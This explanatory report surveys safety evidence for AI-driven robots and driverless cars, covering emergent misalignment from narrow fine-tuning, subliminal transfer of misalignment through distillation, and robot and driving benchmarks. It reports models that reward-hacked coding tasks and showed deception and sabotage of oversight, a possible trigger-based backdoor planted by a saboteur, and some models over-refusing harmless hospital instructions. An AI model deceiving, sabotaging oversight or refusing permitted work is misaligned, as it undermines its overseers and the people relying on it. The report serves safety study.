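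Developers can also monitor a model's internal features as it trains. In Wang's experiments, the malicious-character feature became more active when only 5% of the data was bad, before the misalignment tests detected anything. An outside auditor would need access to the model's internal activity to use this method. For a robot, someone would first have to find features that predict dangerous motion.

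### Harmful, flawed and benign data

A robot company is unlikely to train on deliberately harmful examples unless someone has sabotaged its data. Sloppy demonstrations are far more likely, such as sutures that pull too hard on tissue or parcels that land roughly. The closest parallel in the language-model experiments is subtly wrong advice, but the resemblance is weak because a language model was asked to write those wrong answers, whereas a careless demonstrator was trying to do the job well.

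Wang's team also fine-tuned on incorrect data written by people, and broad misalignment appeared only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. If apparent intent matters, as Betley's controls suggest, clumsy demonstrations should cause less broad misalignment than malicious ones. They can still cause faults that spread without any malicious persona. In the Toyota trials, idle frames from unrelated pretraining tasks probably caused a fine-tuned robot to stand still.

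Mistakes could also enter through reinforcement learning. Wang's team rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for inaccurate answers, and it too became misaligned, although nobody had written any bad answers for it to copy. A robot's reward can be wrong less obviously, for instance if it favours speed and does not penalise damage. Wang's team also studied models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks, and found more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment.

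Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals. Training rewards performance on the new task, and the data may contain no examples of when to refuse. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which benign fine-tuning increased the rate of harmful responses by 6.51%, and they saw some loss of alignment even after training on secure code. They therefore measured emergent misalignment as the difference between models trained on insecure and secure code, to separate it from the general effects of fine-tuning.

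This kind of loss can happen without any change of persona. The model may answer ordinary questions normally but comply with a dangerous request that it would once have refused. A company that fine-tunes a language-capable robot, even on good demonstrations, would still have to check afterwards that the robot refuses the dangerous requests it refused before.

### Subliminal learning

Distillation can pass on misalignment even when the training examples look harmless, an effect known as subliminal learning. In an early example, Cloud and colleagues had a teacher model that favoured owls generate sequences of numbers with no reference to birds. A student model trained on those numbers also came to favour owls.

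Askin's team made teachers misaligned on one narrow task, then had them train students on harmless prompts. They tested three ways of doing this. The student could copy the teacher's answers, match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, or write its own answers and have the teacher score each word. The team removed harmful answers from the data for the first two methods. For one Llama model, these were the rates of misaligned answers on average:

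| Training method | With varied everyday prompts | With maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the teacher's answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Write answers for the teacher to score | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Match all the teacher's probabilities | 71.5% | 31.8% |

The original model's rate was 6.7% and the teachers' was 83.3%. Elsewhere, the paper gives 28.0% instead of 31.8%. Students that matched a misaligned teacher's probabilities on maths answers reached 21.8%, even when the answers came from the dataset. The data affected how much misalignment passed to the student, and the teacher determined which topics and tasks the misalignment affected most. Inspecting the examples is therefore not enough, because the scores or probabilities also carry information about the teacher.

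The effect seems to require teacher and student to start from the same model. Cloud's team did not observe it when the two had different starting models, and a short calculation shows why a shared start matters. Suppose both begin with weights θ₀, and harmful fine-tuning moves the teacher to θ₀ + Δ. Let J describe how the model's outputs on some harmless input respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, and one training step to reduce the squared difference moves the student's weights by:

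u = η · Jᵀ · J · Δ

Here η is the learning rate. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is:

Δ · u = η · ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

This can't be negative, so for small changes, imitating the teacher on any input either moves the student partly in the teacher's direction or causes no movement along that direction. The argument fails if the two start from different weights, because J would then differ between them. All of Askin's students started from the same model as their teacher, so those experiments don't test what happens when the starting weights differ.

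By this reasoning, a compact student with a different design from its teacher, such as Shi's 158-million-parameter model, should be less exposed to subliminal learning, though it can still copy any bad movements that its teacher produces on the training inputs. The risk is greater when a company distils one fine-tuned copy of a generalist into another, or merges several specialists into a student that starts from the same pretrained weights. The same concern applies to distilled driving models.

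### From text to motion

These experiments scored text, but robots cause harm through their movements. Sinha and colleagues distinguish misaligned reasoning, such as planning to cut a building's power at the wrong time, from misaligned action, such as crushing a bag of crisps while carrying out a reasonable plan. A robot's actions can also contradict its stated reasoning. Good behaviour in text is therefore weak evidence of safe motion. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) found that, without any fine-tuning, general AI models refused 73% of harmful requests in text but only 18% to 25% when they controlled a simulated robot.

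Harmful fine-tuning could affect a robot's motion more strongly or more weakly than it affects text. A VLA's action output uses features from its backbone, so a change in those features can change how the arm moves. But *Actions as Language* (2025) also warns that robot training can overwrite the backbone's general knowledge. If it does, it may already have weakened what a malicious persona would draw on, and it might also remove refusals. Language models that plan a robot's steps, including those fine-tuned on medical text, are closer to the models in these experiments because they still output words.

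Literature searches found no study that measures a VLA's actions after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, although one may exist. The closest is *HazardArena*, in which Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four VLAs on safe demonstrations only, then tested the models on pairs of tasks with almost the same movements, such as putting a power bank on a tray or on a stove. As the models improved at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the dangerous ones. On a real robot arm, π0 carried out the dangerous tasks 39.6% of the time, a rate that fell to 0.4% after the team added examples of refusal.

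This shows that harmless fine-tuning can make a robot better at dangerous tasks. It does not show emergent misalignment, because the robot was following instructions. It also does not show a loss of refusals, because nobody had shown that the VLAs would refuse before fine-tuning. The improvement from refusal examples is less reliable too, because the models tended to rely on surface patterns to tell the safe and dangerous versions apart when they looked or sounded alike.

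Chen's paired tasks could be used to test directly for emergent misalignment in a robot's movements. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a VLA on demonstrations that damage objects in a single task, with instructions that don't mention the damage, and another on careful demonstrations of the same task. A third copy could be trained on the damaging demonstrations with explicit instructions to cause the damage, as in Betley's control. If only the first copy then caused more damage in unrelated tasks, that would be strong evidence of emergent misalignment.

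### Shortcuts in narrow models

Fine-tuning a policy that has learned only to suture can't strengthen malicious characters learned from web text or weaken general refusals, because the policy has neither. Bad demonstrations can still make it suture badly, and a saboteur could train it to make a dangerous movement when a certain object appears. But the damage would be limited to the movements it can make, and its makers could look for the cause in a much smaller dataset than a generalist's. A narrow model with a pretrained image encoder inherits some features from outside its task, though far fewer than a model with a full language backbone.

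Narrow models can also learn shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the right action in the training data for the wrong reason. Suppose that a mark on a practice pad always lies exactly where the needle should enter. A policy could aim using any mixture of the wound's position c and the mark's position s:

a = w·c + (1 − w)·s

In the demonstrations, c and s are the same, so every value of w gives the same training loss and the data can't show which feature matters. If training settled on w = 0.3 and the mark later moved 10 mm from the correct point, the robot would miss by 7 mm. More demonstrations with the same pad would not help, but moving the mark between demonstrations would.

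ACT's performance fell sharply in the thread-holding trial without the familiar blue drape, which is consistent with a shortcut of this kind. Generalists learn shortcuts too. In the LIBERO tests, VLAs ignored their instructions and relied on familiar object positions. Broad pretraining may make some shortcuts less likely while adding possible routes to misalignment that a narrow model lacks.

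## Tests of harmful instructions and unsafe scenes in robot control

A well-trained robot can still cause harm if someone gives it a harmful instruction, or if it carries out a familiar action where that action is dangerous. Most work on robot safety has dealt with physical safety, which Sinha and colleagues define as keeping a robot and its surroundings out of unsafe physical states, such as collisions. Semantic safety depends on what the objects in a scene are and how people use them. Leaving a blanket on a space heater takes much the same movement as leaving it on a shelf, and nobody can list every such case in advance.

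The forum post *open questions in physical ai safety* argues that existing methods handle collisions and force limits well, mostly regardless of which model controls the robot, but that judging whether an action suits its context became a problem with foundation models. A narrow model can also act in the wrong context, but its makers can often keep it out of contexts they have not planned for.

### A simulated hospital attendant

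Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, tested 72 language models as planners for a robot that looks after hospital patients. The test used 30 harmful instructions in each of nine categories, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or giving one patient another's medication. GPT-4.1 wrote the instructions, except in three categories where it refused and a smaller model wrote them instead. GPT-5 judged that all 270 instructions violated the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics.

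Each model received a description of a room with three patients, a nurse, a visitor and medical equipment, along with a list of 11 robot skills. It could refuse an instruction or reply with a skill to carry out. GPT-5.4 then judged whether the response violated any of the principles. The benchmark scores only the plans and assumes that the robot carries out every valid command correctly. A real robot might fail to carry out a harmful plan or do damage while following a harmless one.

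On average, the models violated the principles in 54.4% of cases, with rates from 6.3% to 98.1%. The median was 23.7% for the 26 proprietary models and 72.8% for the 46 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. This gap matters to hospitals because privacy rules often make it hard to send patient data to an outside company, and a model that runs on the hospital's own computers will usually be open-weight.

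Larger and newer models were safer. For the open-weight models, the researchers' regression predicts a violation rate v, in per cent, of:

v = 69.2 − 10.5·s − 13.0·t

Here s is the model's size on a logarithmic scale and t is its release date, both in standard deviations from the average. A model one standard deviation larger and newer than average would still violate the principles about 46% of the time. The newest models in the study date from April 2026, so current ones may do better. But robots often use small backbones to respond quickly, and π0's has only 3 billion parameters.

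The models were more likely to refuse instructions to steal or destroy things than instructions to delay an emergency response or adjust a device. Some of the device instructions are ambiguous. One is to increase the oxygen from a life-support machine immediately, which a nurse might legitimately ask for. The benchmark counts this as unauthorised, so the results in that category probably cover both obviously harmful instructions and ones that lack the context needed to judge them.

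A model could also score well by refusing everything, so the researchers rewrote each instruction as a harmless one. The models refused 11.9% of these on average, and models with low violation rates did not generally refuse more of them. Exceptions included Gemini 2.5 Flash, which refused 46.3%. In a hospital, a robot that refuses to fetch equipment can also put a patient at risk.

### Medical fine-tuning and refusals

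Nakao and Takemoto also compared 14 medically fine-tuned models with their general-purpose counterparts. The medical models' violation rate was 3.4 percentage points lower on average, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.45), and only 7 of the 14 were safer than their counterparts.

The average combines gains and losses in safety. The UltraMedical models were safer than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. MedGemma was safer than its counterpart at 27 billion parameters and less safe at 4 billion. A hospital would therefore need to test the particular version it plans to use to know whether medical training has made it more or less safe.

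This comparison is weak evidence about how fine-tuning affects a model that starts with strong refusals. Most of the medical models were built on Llama, and every Llama model in the study violated the principles more than 60% of the time, so fine-tuning had few refusals to remove.

Adding a reminder to behave responsibly to the prompts of the 17 models with violation rates above 80% lowered their average rate only from 90.1% to 84.6%. The reminder also made the small MedGemma refuse 96.3% of the harmless instructions, up from 7.0%.

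### Familiar actions in dangerous scenes

*HazardArena*, a benchmark by Chen and colleagues, uses paired safe and dangerous tasks to test models that output motion. Its 51 scenarios cover seven kinds of hazard, including fire, electricity, chemicals and damage to property. The main experiments used ten task pairs and four VLAs.

A robot can fail at a dangerous task because it is clumsy. The researchers therefore also recorded whether it got as far as a position from which harm was imminent, even if it then dropped the object. These are averages in simulation for two of the models, before and after the team added examples of refusal to the training data:

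| Model and training | Completed safe task | Completed dangerous task | Came close to harm or completed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter, safe examples only | 25% | 22% | 44% |
| VLA-Adapter, with refusals | 26% | 1% | 3% |
| π0, safe examples only | 36% | 33% | 61% |
| π0, with refusals | 36% | 4% | 6% |

Without refusal examples, both models completed the dangerous tasks almost as often as the safe ones. Completion rates can also be misleading about which model is safer. When told to insert an object into a power socket, a VLA called NORA succeeded slightly less often than VLA-Adapter (34% against 36%) but came close to harm much more often (62% against 46%).

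After refusal training, π0 on a real arm completed the dangerous task in 2 of 500 trials (0.4%). The trials used harmless stand-ins, such as a soft mannequin for a baby. With that many trials, the true rate could be as high as about 1.4%, which may be too high for a robot that works near people all day. The refusal training examples also came from the same kinds of scenario as the tests, so the result doesn't show that π0 would refuse when the hazard is unfamiliar.

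In *RoboShackles*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) edited photographs of robot scenes to add hazards, such as a knife near a hand or an overfull sink, and checked whether 13 robot models would stay still. Ten models moved in every scene, and the other three moved in more than 95%. But the test counts almost any movement as unsafe, including movement away from the hazard, so these figures don't measure how often the models would injure someone.

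The team then fine-tuned one of the models, WoG, on 6,000 ordinary recordings and 6,000 hazardous scenes in which the correct action was to do nothing. Afterward, WoG moved in 9.67% of hazardous scenes, down from 98.92%. Its average success on one set of ordinary tasks fell from 73.7% to 64.1%, with smaller losses on others. Staying still would also be wrong for some machines. A surgical robot could make matters worse if it froze with a needle halfway through tissue or let go of a bleeding vessel.

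Neither benchmark included a narrow model. A narrow model trained only on safe demonstrations would probably also continue in a dangerous scene, because it too would have no examples of stopping.

### Breaking safety rules on the way to success

A robot can also complete a harmless task in an unsafe way. In *ManiGuard* (2026), Peng, Wang and colleagues wrote safety rules for 200 simulated household tasks and had software check them at every step. One rule says that the robot must close a jar before lifting it. In the notation of temporal logic, which describes the order of events, this is roughly:

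(not lifted) W closed

W stands for "weak until". The jar must stay on the table until the robot closes it, and if the robot never closes it, the jar must stay there permanently. Other rules forbid the robot from toppling, dropping or spilling things.

The team fine-tuned π0, π0.5, GR00T N1.6 and SmolVLA on demonstrations that had all passed the same checks, but 6% to 21% of successful runs still broke a rule, depending on the model. A buyer who compared only success rates would miss a difference between π0 and π0.5. They completed almost the same share of tasks, 32.0% and 31.8%, but π0 broke a rule in 23.8% of all its runs and π0.5 in 17.5%.

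A robot that never touches anything breaks no rules, so the researchers separated the overall violation rate into two parts:

violation rate = share of runs in which the robot touches a task object × violation rate in those runs

Before fine-tuning, π0.5 touched something in about 41% of runs and committed a violation in about 54% of those, for an overall violation rate of about 22%. Fine-tuning raised the first figure to 84% and cut the second to 21%, so the overall rate fell only to about 18%. SmolVLA's violation rate in the runs where it touched something also fell, but its overall rate rose from 16.8% to 37.3% because it had rarely touched anything before fine-tuning. A manufacturer that improves a robot's skill may therefore see more accidents per shift even as each attempt becomes safer.

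More demonstrations did not reliably help. When the task was to put an object in a cabinet, π0.5 rarely finished safely with anywhere from 8 to 40 demonstrations per task. Peng and colleagues suggest that models may need recordings of near-failures and recoveries, which a dataset of clean, safe successes leaves out. If so, a narrow model would need those recordings too.

Violation rates in the simulator also poorly predicted those on a real robot. The researchers repeated some tasks on a real arm and compared simulated and real rates across 12 combinations of model, task and condition. The correlation was 0.91 for task success but only 0.09 for violations. The real scenes only approximated the simulated ones, and a person scored them instead of the software. Even so, a hospital or factory should not use a simulated violation rate to estimate how often its own robot will cause damage.

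### Discrimination by robots run on language models

A robot that decides whom to help or trust can also treat people unfairly. Hundt, Azeem and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, tested for this with SayCan's method of choosing actions. The preprint version sets it out. Given an instruction i and a list of permitted options, the robot takes the option l that the language model rates most probable:

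l* = argmax p(l | i)

One prompt described a factory robot that had to place low, medium or high trust in a person. The researchers varied the person's description and compared the answers. Models labelled "gypsy" and "mute" people untrustworthy, but not "european" or "able-bodied" people. The team also found direct discrimination in prompts about security, rescue and task assignment. Limiting the models to a fixed list of answers did not prevent the discrimination, because they could still choose different answers for different people.

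The models also accepted some dangerous or unlawful instructions, such as to take away a person's mobility aid. Every model approved at least one command that could cause serious harm, according to a Carnegie Mellon University summary (Lindahl, 2025). These are older models, however, and the researchers deliberately included personal characteristics in the prompts. A robot that never receives such information has less basis for discrimination, although it might infer some of it from a camera or a conversation.

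Fair treatment is also harder to define than a collision. Ng and Kasneci (2026) point out in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* that cultures differ on how much age, status or group size should affect who gets help first, while most audits of language models centre on English.

Narrow models can discriminate too. The preprint cites audits in which person detectors used in social robots were more likely to miss children, women and people with darker skin. A mobile robot with such a detector could be more dangerous to these groups, whatever model plans its work. But a policy that only sutures or sorts parcels is never used to decide whom to trust, so it has fewer opportunities to discriminate.

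### Fixed menus and open commands

Sinha and colleagues argue that training a robot to follow free-form instructions also makes it easier to misuse, and that the scope for misuse grows with the robot's skills. The user may be testing the robot's limits or may intend serious harm. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond alignment*, published in *Science Robotics*, that people can also manipulate such systems into unsafe actions despite their safeguards.

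A fixed menu removes much of this risk. If a robot has ten commands that each do one thing, there are 10,000 (10⁴) possible sequences of four commands, few enough to run through in a simulator. The hospital attendant has only 11 skills, but they can apply to different objects and places. If each skill could apply to 20 things, there would be 220 possible steps and about 2.3 billion (220⁴) four-step plans. Staff could also word the request for each plan in many ways.

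A company can also limit a fine-tuned generalist to a menu by giving staff only a few buttons, as long as nobody can reach the text input behind them. If it puts a language model in charge of narrow skills, the robot may accept harmful instructions even though each skill is narrow. Buyers therefore need to ask who can send the robot commands and in what form, as well as what kind of model moves the arm. A menu also doesn't check whether the scene is safe, so a surgeon can press the right button when the instrument is in the wrong place.

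The argument for a generalist is that it might recognise the danger. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), an account of the *Science Robotics* article, gives the example of hot water, which is fine to pour into a mug but not onto someone's hand. A narrow model trained only on pouring into mugs may have no representation of a hand. A web-trained backbone probably has one, but this representation helps only if it affects the robot's movements.

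So far, vision-language-action models (VLAs) usually do not avoid harmful actions without extra training. In *HazardArena*, a separate vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-32B, looked at the scene and the instruction and caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard. Chen's team suggests that the VLAs' own backbones may hold similar knowledge that fine-tuning suppresses or bypasses. This is plausible, but it is unproven because Qwen3-VL-32B has about ten times as many parameters as π0's backbone and may simply know more.

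Including a safety rule in the robot's instruction has mixed effects. Peng's team trained and tested three VLAs this way. Among runs in which the robot touched something, the share without a violation rose by 11 to 13 percentage points on the jar tasks. On tasks with stacked objects, it fell by 8 points for π0.5 and 7 for GR00T N1.6 and rose by 2 for SmolVLA. In principle, a generalist can be given a new rule without new demonstrations, but these models did not follow the rules reliably even after being fine-tuned with them.

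Robey's team recommends three defences, according to Penn Engineering: explicit rules for the model, safety checks at several stages, and training data that includes safety information. The experiments support training most strongly, at least for hazards like those in the training data. They give less support to rules in the prompt, though a general reminder to be responsible is a weak version of an explicit rule.

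Safety checks are the most useful of the three for a company that prefers a narrow model, because a separate general model can do the checking, with power only to allow or stop an action. The position paper *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* argues for separate safeguards of this kind. A narrow robot with such a safeguard could recognise some hazards without accepting open-ended commands.

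Such a check would still need to be tested for the robot's particular job. Qwen3-VL-32B missed every property hazard in *HazardArena* and wrongly flagged a third of the safe tasks in the fire category. Sinha's group warns that a robot with many uses may need safeguards with an equally broad understanding of safety. A parcel robot in a fenced cell needs a check that covers far fewer hazards, and its maker can stage most of them in tests beforehand. Surgery is harder even for a robot with one task, because bleeding or unusual anatomy can make an otherwise correct movement dangerous. None of these benchmarks includes either condition.

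## Evidence from driving models and driverless fleets

Of the three fields, only driving already has large numbers of robots run by learned models working among the public. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, a scale that no surgical or industrial trial comes close to. However, a driverless car combines several kinds of model with sensors, maps and human help, so it is hard to attribute its crash record to any one of them.

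### How the companies build their systems

Companies in this field argue mainly about end-to-end driving, in which one network turns sensor data directly into a path or steering commands. The alternative divides the work among modules, such as one that finds pedestrians and another that plans the path. Whether a system is end-to-end is a separate question from whether its models are narrow or general. An end-to-end network trained only on driving recordings is narrow, and a modular system can include a generalist.

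Waymo's system mixes the two approaches. The company's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large foundation model with two encoders. One combines camera, radar and lidar data (lidar measures distance with lasers) for fast reactions. The other is a vision-language model that Waymo trained using Google's Gemini and fine-tuned on its own driving data. It is meant to interpret rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is physically clear. A decoder uses the output of both encoders to predict what other road users will do and to propose a path.

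Waymo's foundation model is too large to run in a car. Waymo adapts it to three jobs (driving, simulating traffic and criticising the driving) and distils each version into a smaller student. The student in the car is used only for driving, but its teacher was adapted from a general model. Waymo says that the student's design mirrors the foundation model's structure. Subliminal learning also seems to require that the two start from the same weights, and Waymo does not say whether they do.

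A separate layer on board then checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that a few large models are easier to maintain and improve than many small modules, but that a purely end-to-end network makes decisions that are hard to trace. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, adds that even the largest models still hallucinate. A critic could reply that the checking layer also relies on AI and can stop only the errors it detects.

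Waymo also says that vision-language models are too slow to control a car by themselves. *DriveAgent-R1* (Zheng, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports timings that support this. Its driving model has only 3 billion parameters but took 6.74 seconds per decision on a data-centre processor, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel about 94 metres. Much of the delay probably comes from writing out the reasoning, so a model that outputs a path directly could be much faster.

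Wayve and Tesla use end-to-end learning. Wayve, a London company, trains one model to drive without detailed maps and argues that the model can transfer to new cities and new makes of car. Tesla relies on cameras, without lidar, and in 2024 replaced most of its hand-written driving code with networks trained on video from customers' cars. Oh (2025), in *LaViPlan*, gives the usual technical argument that fixed interfaces between modules lose information and that modules with separate goals may not produce good driving together. But Oh also warns that end-to-end systems can discard important visual details and still generalise poorly to rare situations. Waymo argues that a system can combine the benefits of end-to-end and modular designs. Its model is trained end to end but also outputs objects and lanes in a form that other software can check.

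Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems to carmakers, argues for separate, redundant modules. One subsystem detects hazards with cameras alone and another with radar and lidar. If they miss a given hazard with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the chance that both miss it is:

P = p₁p₂ + ρ · √[p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here ρ is the correlation between the two subsystems' misses. If each subsystem misses 1 hazard in 10,000 and the misses are independent (ρ = 0), both miss only 1 in 100 million. With a correlation of just 0.01, both miss about 1 in a million, a hundred times as many. The benefit of redundancy depends on how independent the failures are. Extra sensors help little if both subsystems detect a row of cones and the planner still treats the lane as open. And if either subsystem can stop the car, the car brakes for false alarms from either one.

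NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 is closer to a fine-tuned generalist. According to *VLM-AutoDrive* (Bhat, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a paper also from NVIDIA, it builds on Cosmos-Reason, a vision-language model trained in physical common sense. Alpamayo-R1 writes out its reasoning as it plans a path, which is meant to help in rare and dangerous situations. Its developers used reinforcement learning to align the reasoning with the actions. Engineers could read why a car chose its path, provided the explanation is accurate.

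### Vision-language models as drivers

Studies of individual models give more detail than the companies do. They have found, for example, that a general vision-language model can plan from text and neglect the camera. A driving model usually receives the car's speed and navigation instructions as text, and these are often enough to predict the next action.

Zheng and colleagues tried to correct this by first fine-tuning a general model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on 530,000 questions and answers about traffic scenes. They then trained it to choose a speed and a direction for each of the next four two-second steps. A second copy skipped the traffic questions but had the same training in planning. To see how much each copy used the camera, the researchers took the images away:

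| Starting model | Accuracy with images | Accuracy without images | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model | 43.56% | 38.79% | 11.0% |
| After driving questions | 45.42% | 38.24% | 15.8% |

The driving-specific training made the model depend more on images, as intended. But it kept about 84% of its accuracy without them, so most of its score still came from text. Accuracy rose by 1.86 points on 1,500 test cases, a gain small enough that it could be chance.

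Accuracy here means agreement with what the recorded driver did. People who took the same test scored only 49.29%, presumably because a scene often allows more than one sensible action. The model came close to both that and GPT-5's 47.97%, but these scores are weak evidence of how safely any of them would drive.

The paper also comes close to comparing narrow and general models. On nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings, a version of DriveAgent-R1, the general model, predicted the human driver's path over three seconds with an average error of 0.28 metres. VAD-Base and UniAD, two driving networks without a language model, had errors of 0.37 and 0.69 metres. Yet DriveAgent-R1's planned paths were no safer as measured by collision rate. They led to a collision 0.14% of the time, compared with 0.14% for VAD-Base and 0.12% for UniAD.

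These models were all tested on recordings, where the car stays on its recorded course whatever path the model plans, so errors cannot compound. The traffic does not react to the planned path either, which is why Waymo considers such tests insufficient. Waymo trains in a simulator where other vehicles respond.

Oh's study concerns roadworks, which have also given Waymo trouble. The models had to look at one photograph and draw the car's future path on it. These are the average errors, as a percentage of the image size:

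| Model | Straighter paths | More curved paths |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B, no fine-tuning | 52.4 | 52.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, fine-tuned | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| Senna (built for driving), fine-tuned | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| DriveLM (built for driving), fine-tuned | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| LaViPlan | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The general model was useless at the task without fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on about 5,000 examples, it did at least as well as two models that already specialised in driving. For this narrow task, the final fine-tuning mattered far more than whether the starting model knew about driving.

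LaViPlan is the same Qwen model with a last stage of reinforcement learning. Oh was trying to fix a mismatch in which a model describes a scene correctly and then plans a path that does not fit the description. The reward for each answer was:

R = R_format − log(1 + average error) − log(1 + final error)

R_format rewards the model for setting out its reasoning and path in the required form, but no term rewards it for describing the scene truthfully. As the paths improved, the model's descriptions agreed less with those written by people. The share of its descriptions that the human ones supported fell from 44.8% to 37.7%, and the share they contradicted rose from 29.9% to 33.1%.

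Oh interprets this as a shift towards shorter descriptions focused on hazards, and the published examples do mention cones and work vehicles more than scenery. That would explain the missing details better than it would explain the extra contradictions. The study compares descriptions only with human ones, so it doesn't measure how often the model's descriptions conflict with its planned path. Still, an engineer who read the model's reasoning to learn why it chose a path could be misled, and better driving scores wouldn't reveal the problem.

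General models also need further training to recognise a crash. Bhat and colleagues tested Cosmos-Reason1, from the family behind Alpamayo-R1, on 198 dashcam clips split equally among collisions, near-collisions and normal driving. It identified none of the 66 collisions and called almost every clip normal. Its accuracy was 35.35%, compared with 33% for guessing. After fine-tuning, its accuracy rose to 77.27%. It raised only two false alarms but still missed 30 of the 66 collisions.

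The task was difficult partly because a collision may be visible for less than half a second. A model trained on one frame per second reached only 40.91% accuracy, compared with 76.26% at 30 frames. When the researchers kept the natural proportions of training clips, in which collisions are rare, the fine-tuned model again scored zero on collisions. The results may somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because the team cut each video into overlapping clips and describes dividing the clips, rather than the videos, between training and testing. Some test clips may therefore resemble clips the model had trained on.

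Fine-tuning on only questions, captions and answers also left the model unable to write out its reasoning when asked. The team restored this ability by adding examples of reasoning, but the model was then less accurate when it reasoned (63.13%) than when it answered directly (77.27%). By contrast, Zheng's group found that training on their driving questions slightly raised the model's scores on general tests. Whether fine-tuning damages a driving model's other abilities evidently depends on the data, as it did for robot arms.

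### The crash record on surface streets

Waymo publishes a comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers. It covers five urban areas and counts every crash in which a Waymo car was involved, whoever was at fault. These are the crashes with any reported injury per million miles, through June 2026:

| Area | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
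| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The human figures come from police crash reports and traffic counts for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo also gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary within a city.

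Police never learn of about 32% of injury crashes, according to an estimate by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Waymo therefore scales up the human rate. Removing that correction gives:

3.77 × (1 − 0.32) ≈ 2.56, and 1 − 0.67 / 2.56 ≈ 74%

So the reduction would still be about three-quarters if police knew of every crash.

A more serious objection is that the comparison group includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers and people in old cars. Waymo accepts that sober, attentive drivers would be a harder test, but nobody records how many miles such people drive. An insurance study of 25 million Waymo miles addressed the age of the cars by comparing Waymo's vehicles with others from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo's had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. The insurer Swiss Re did this research with Waymo, so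 it is not fully independent.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, found a smaller benefit. Over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo's crash rate in Austin was higher than that of human drivers, but this finding probably rests on few miles, because Waymo opened its public service there only in 2025. The institute also counted minor crashes that Waymo's injury figures leave out.

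The improvement varies greatly by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected at the human rate. For front-to-rear crashes, the figures were 88 and 169. In many of those 88, another driver may have hit the Waymo from behind, but the totals don't separate these cases.

The published percentages imply about 3 crashes causing serious injury or death, against an expected 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Waymo does not yet give a separate figure for deaths because it has driven too few miles. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that it did better.

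### Closed freeways and police signals

Waymo's worst problems of 2026 do not appear in these statistics because they happened on freeways and caused no collisions. In April and May, NHTSA counted 13 cases of Waymo cars entering construction zones in Phoenix and San Francisco (Claims Journal, *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV*, 2026). Some cars had driven past ramp-closure signs (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). Waymo stopped freeway rides in May and recalled cars in June to change the software. Its cars were returning to freeways by 29 July (Holt, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, 2026).

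The change did not solve the problem. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed stretch of US Route 101 south of San Francisco, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 (dates from Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways and called its driverless operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all five areas that had them but continued to operate on surface streets.

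Two recalls followed on 20 November, one for cars that entered closed freeway lanes and one for cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Each covered all 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The first came after cars had entered closed lanes 11 times, and Waymo had no final fix by 28 November (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*). The state wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, and it has given no date for lifting the ban.

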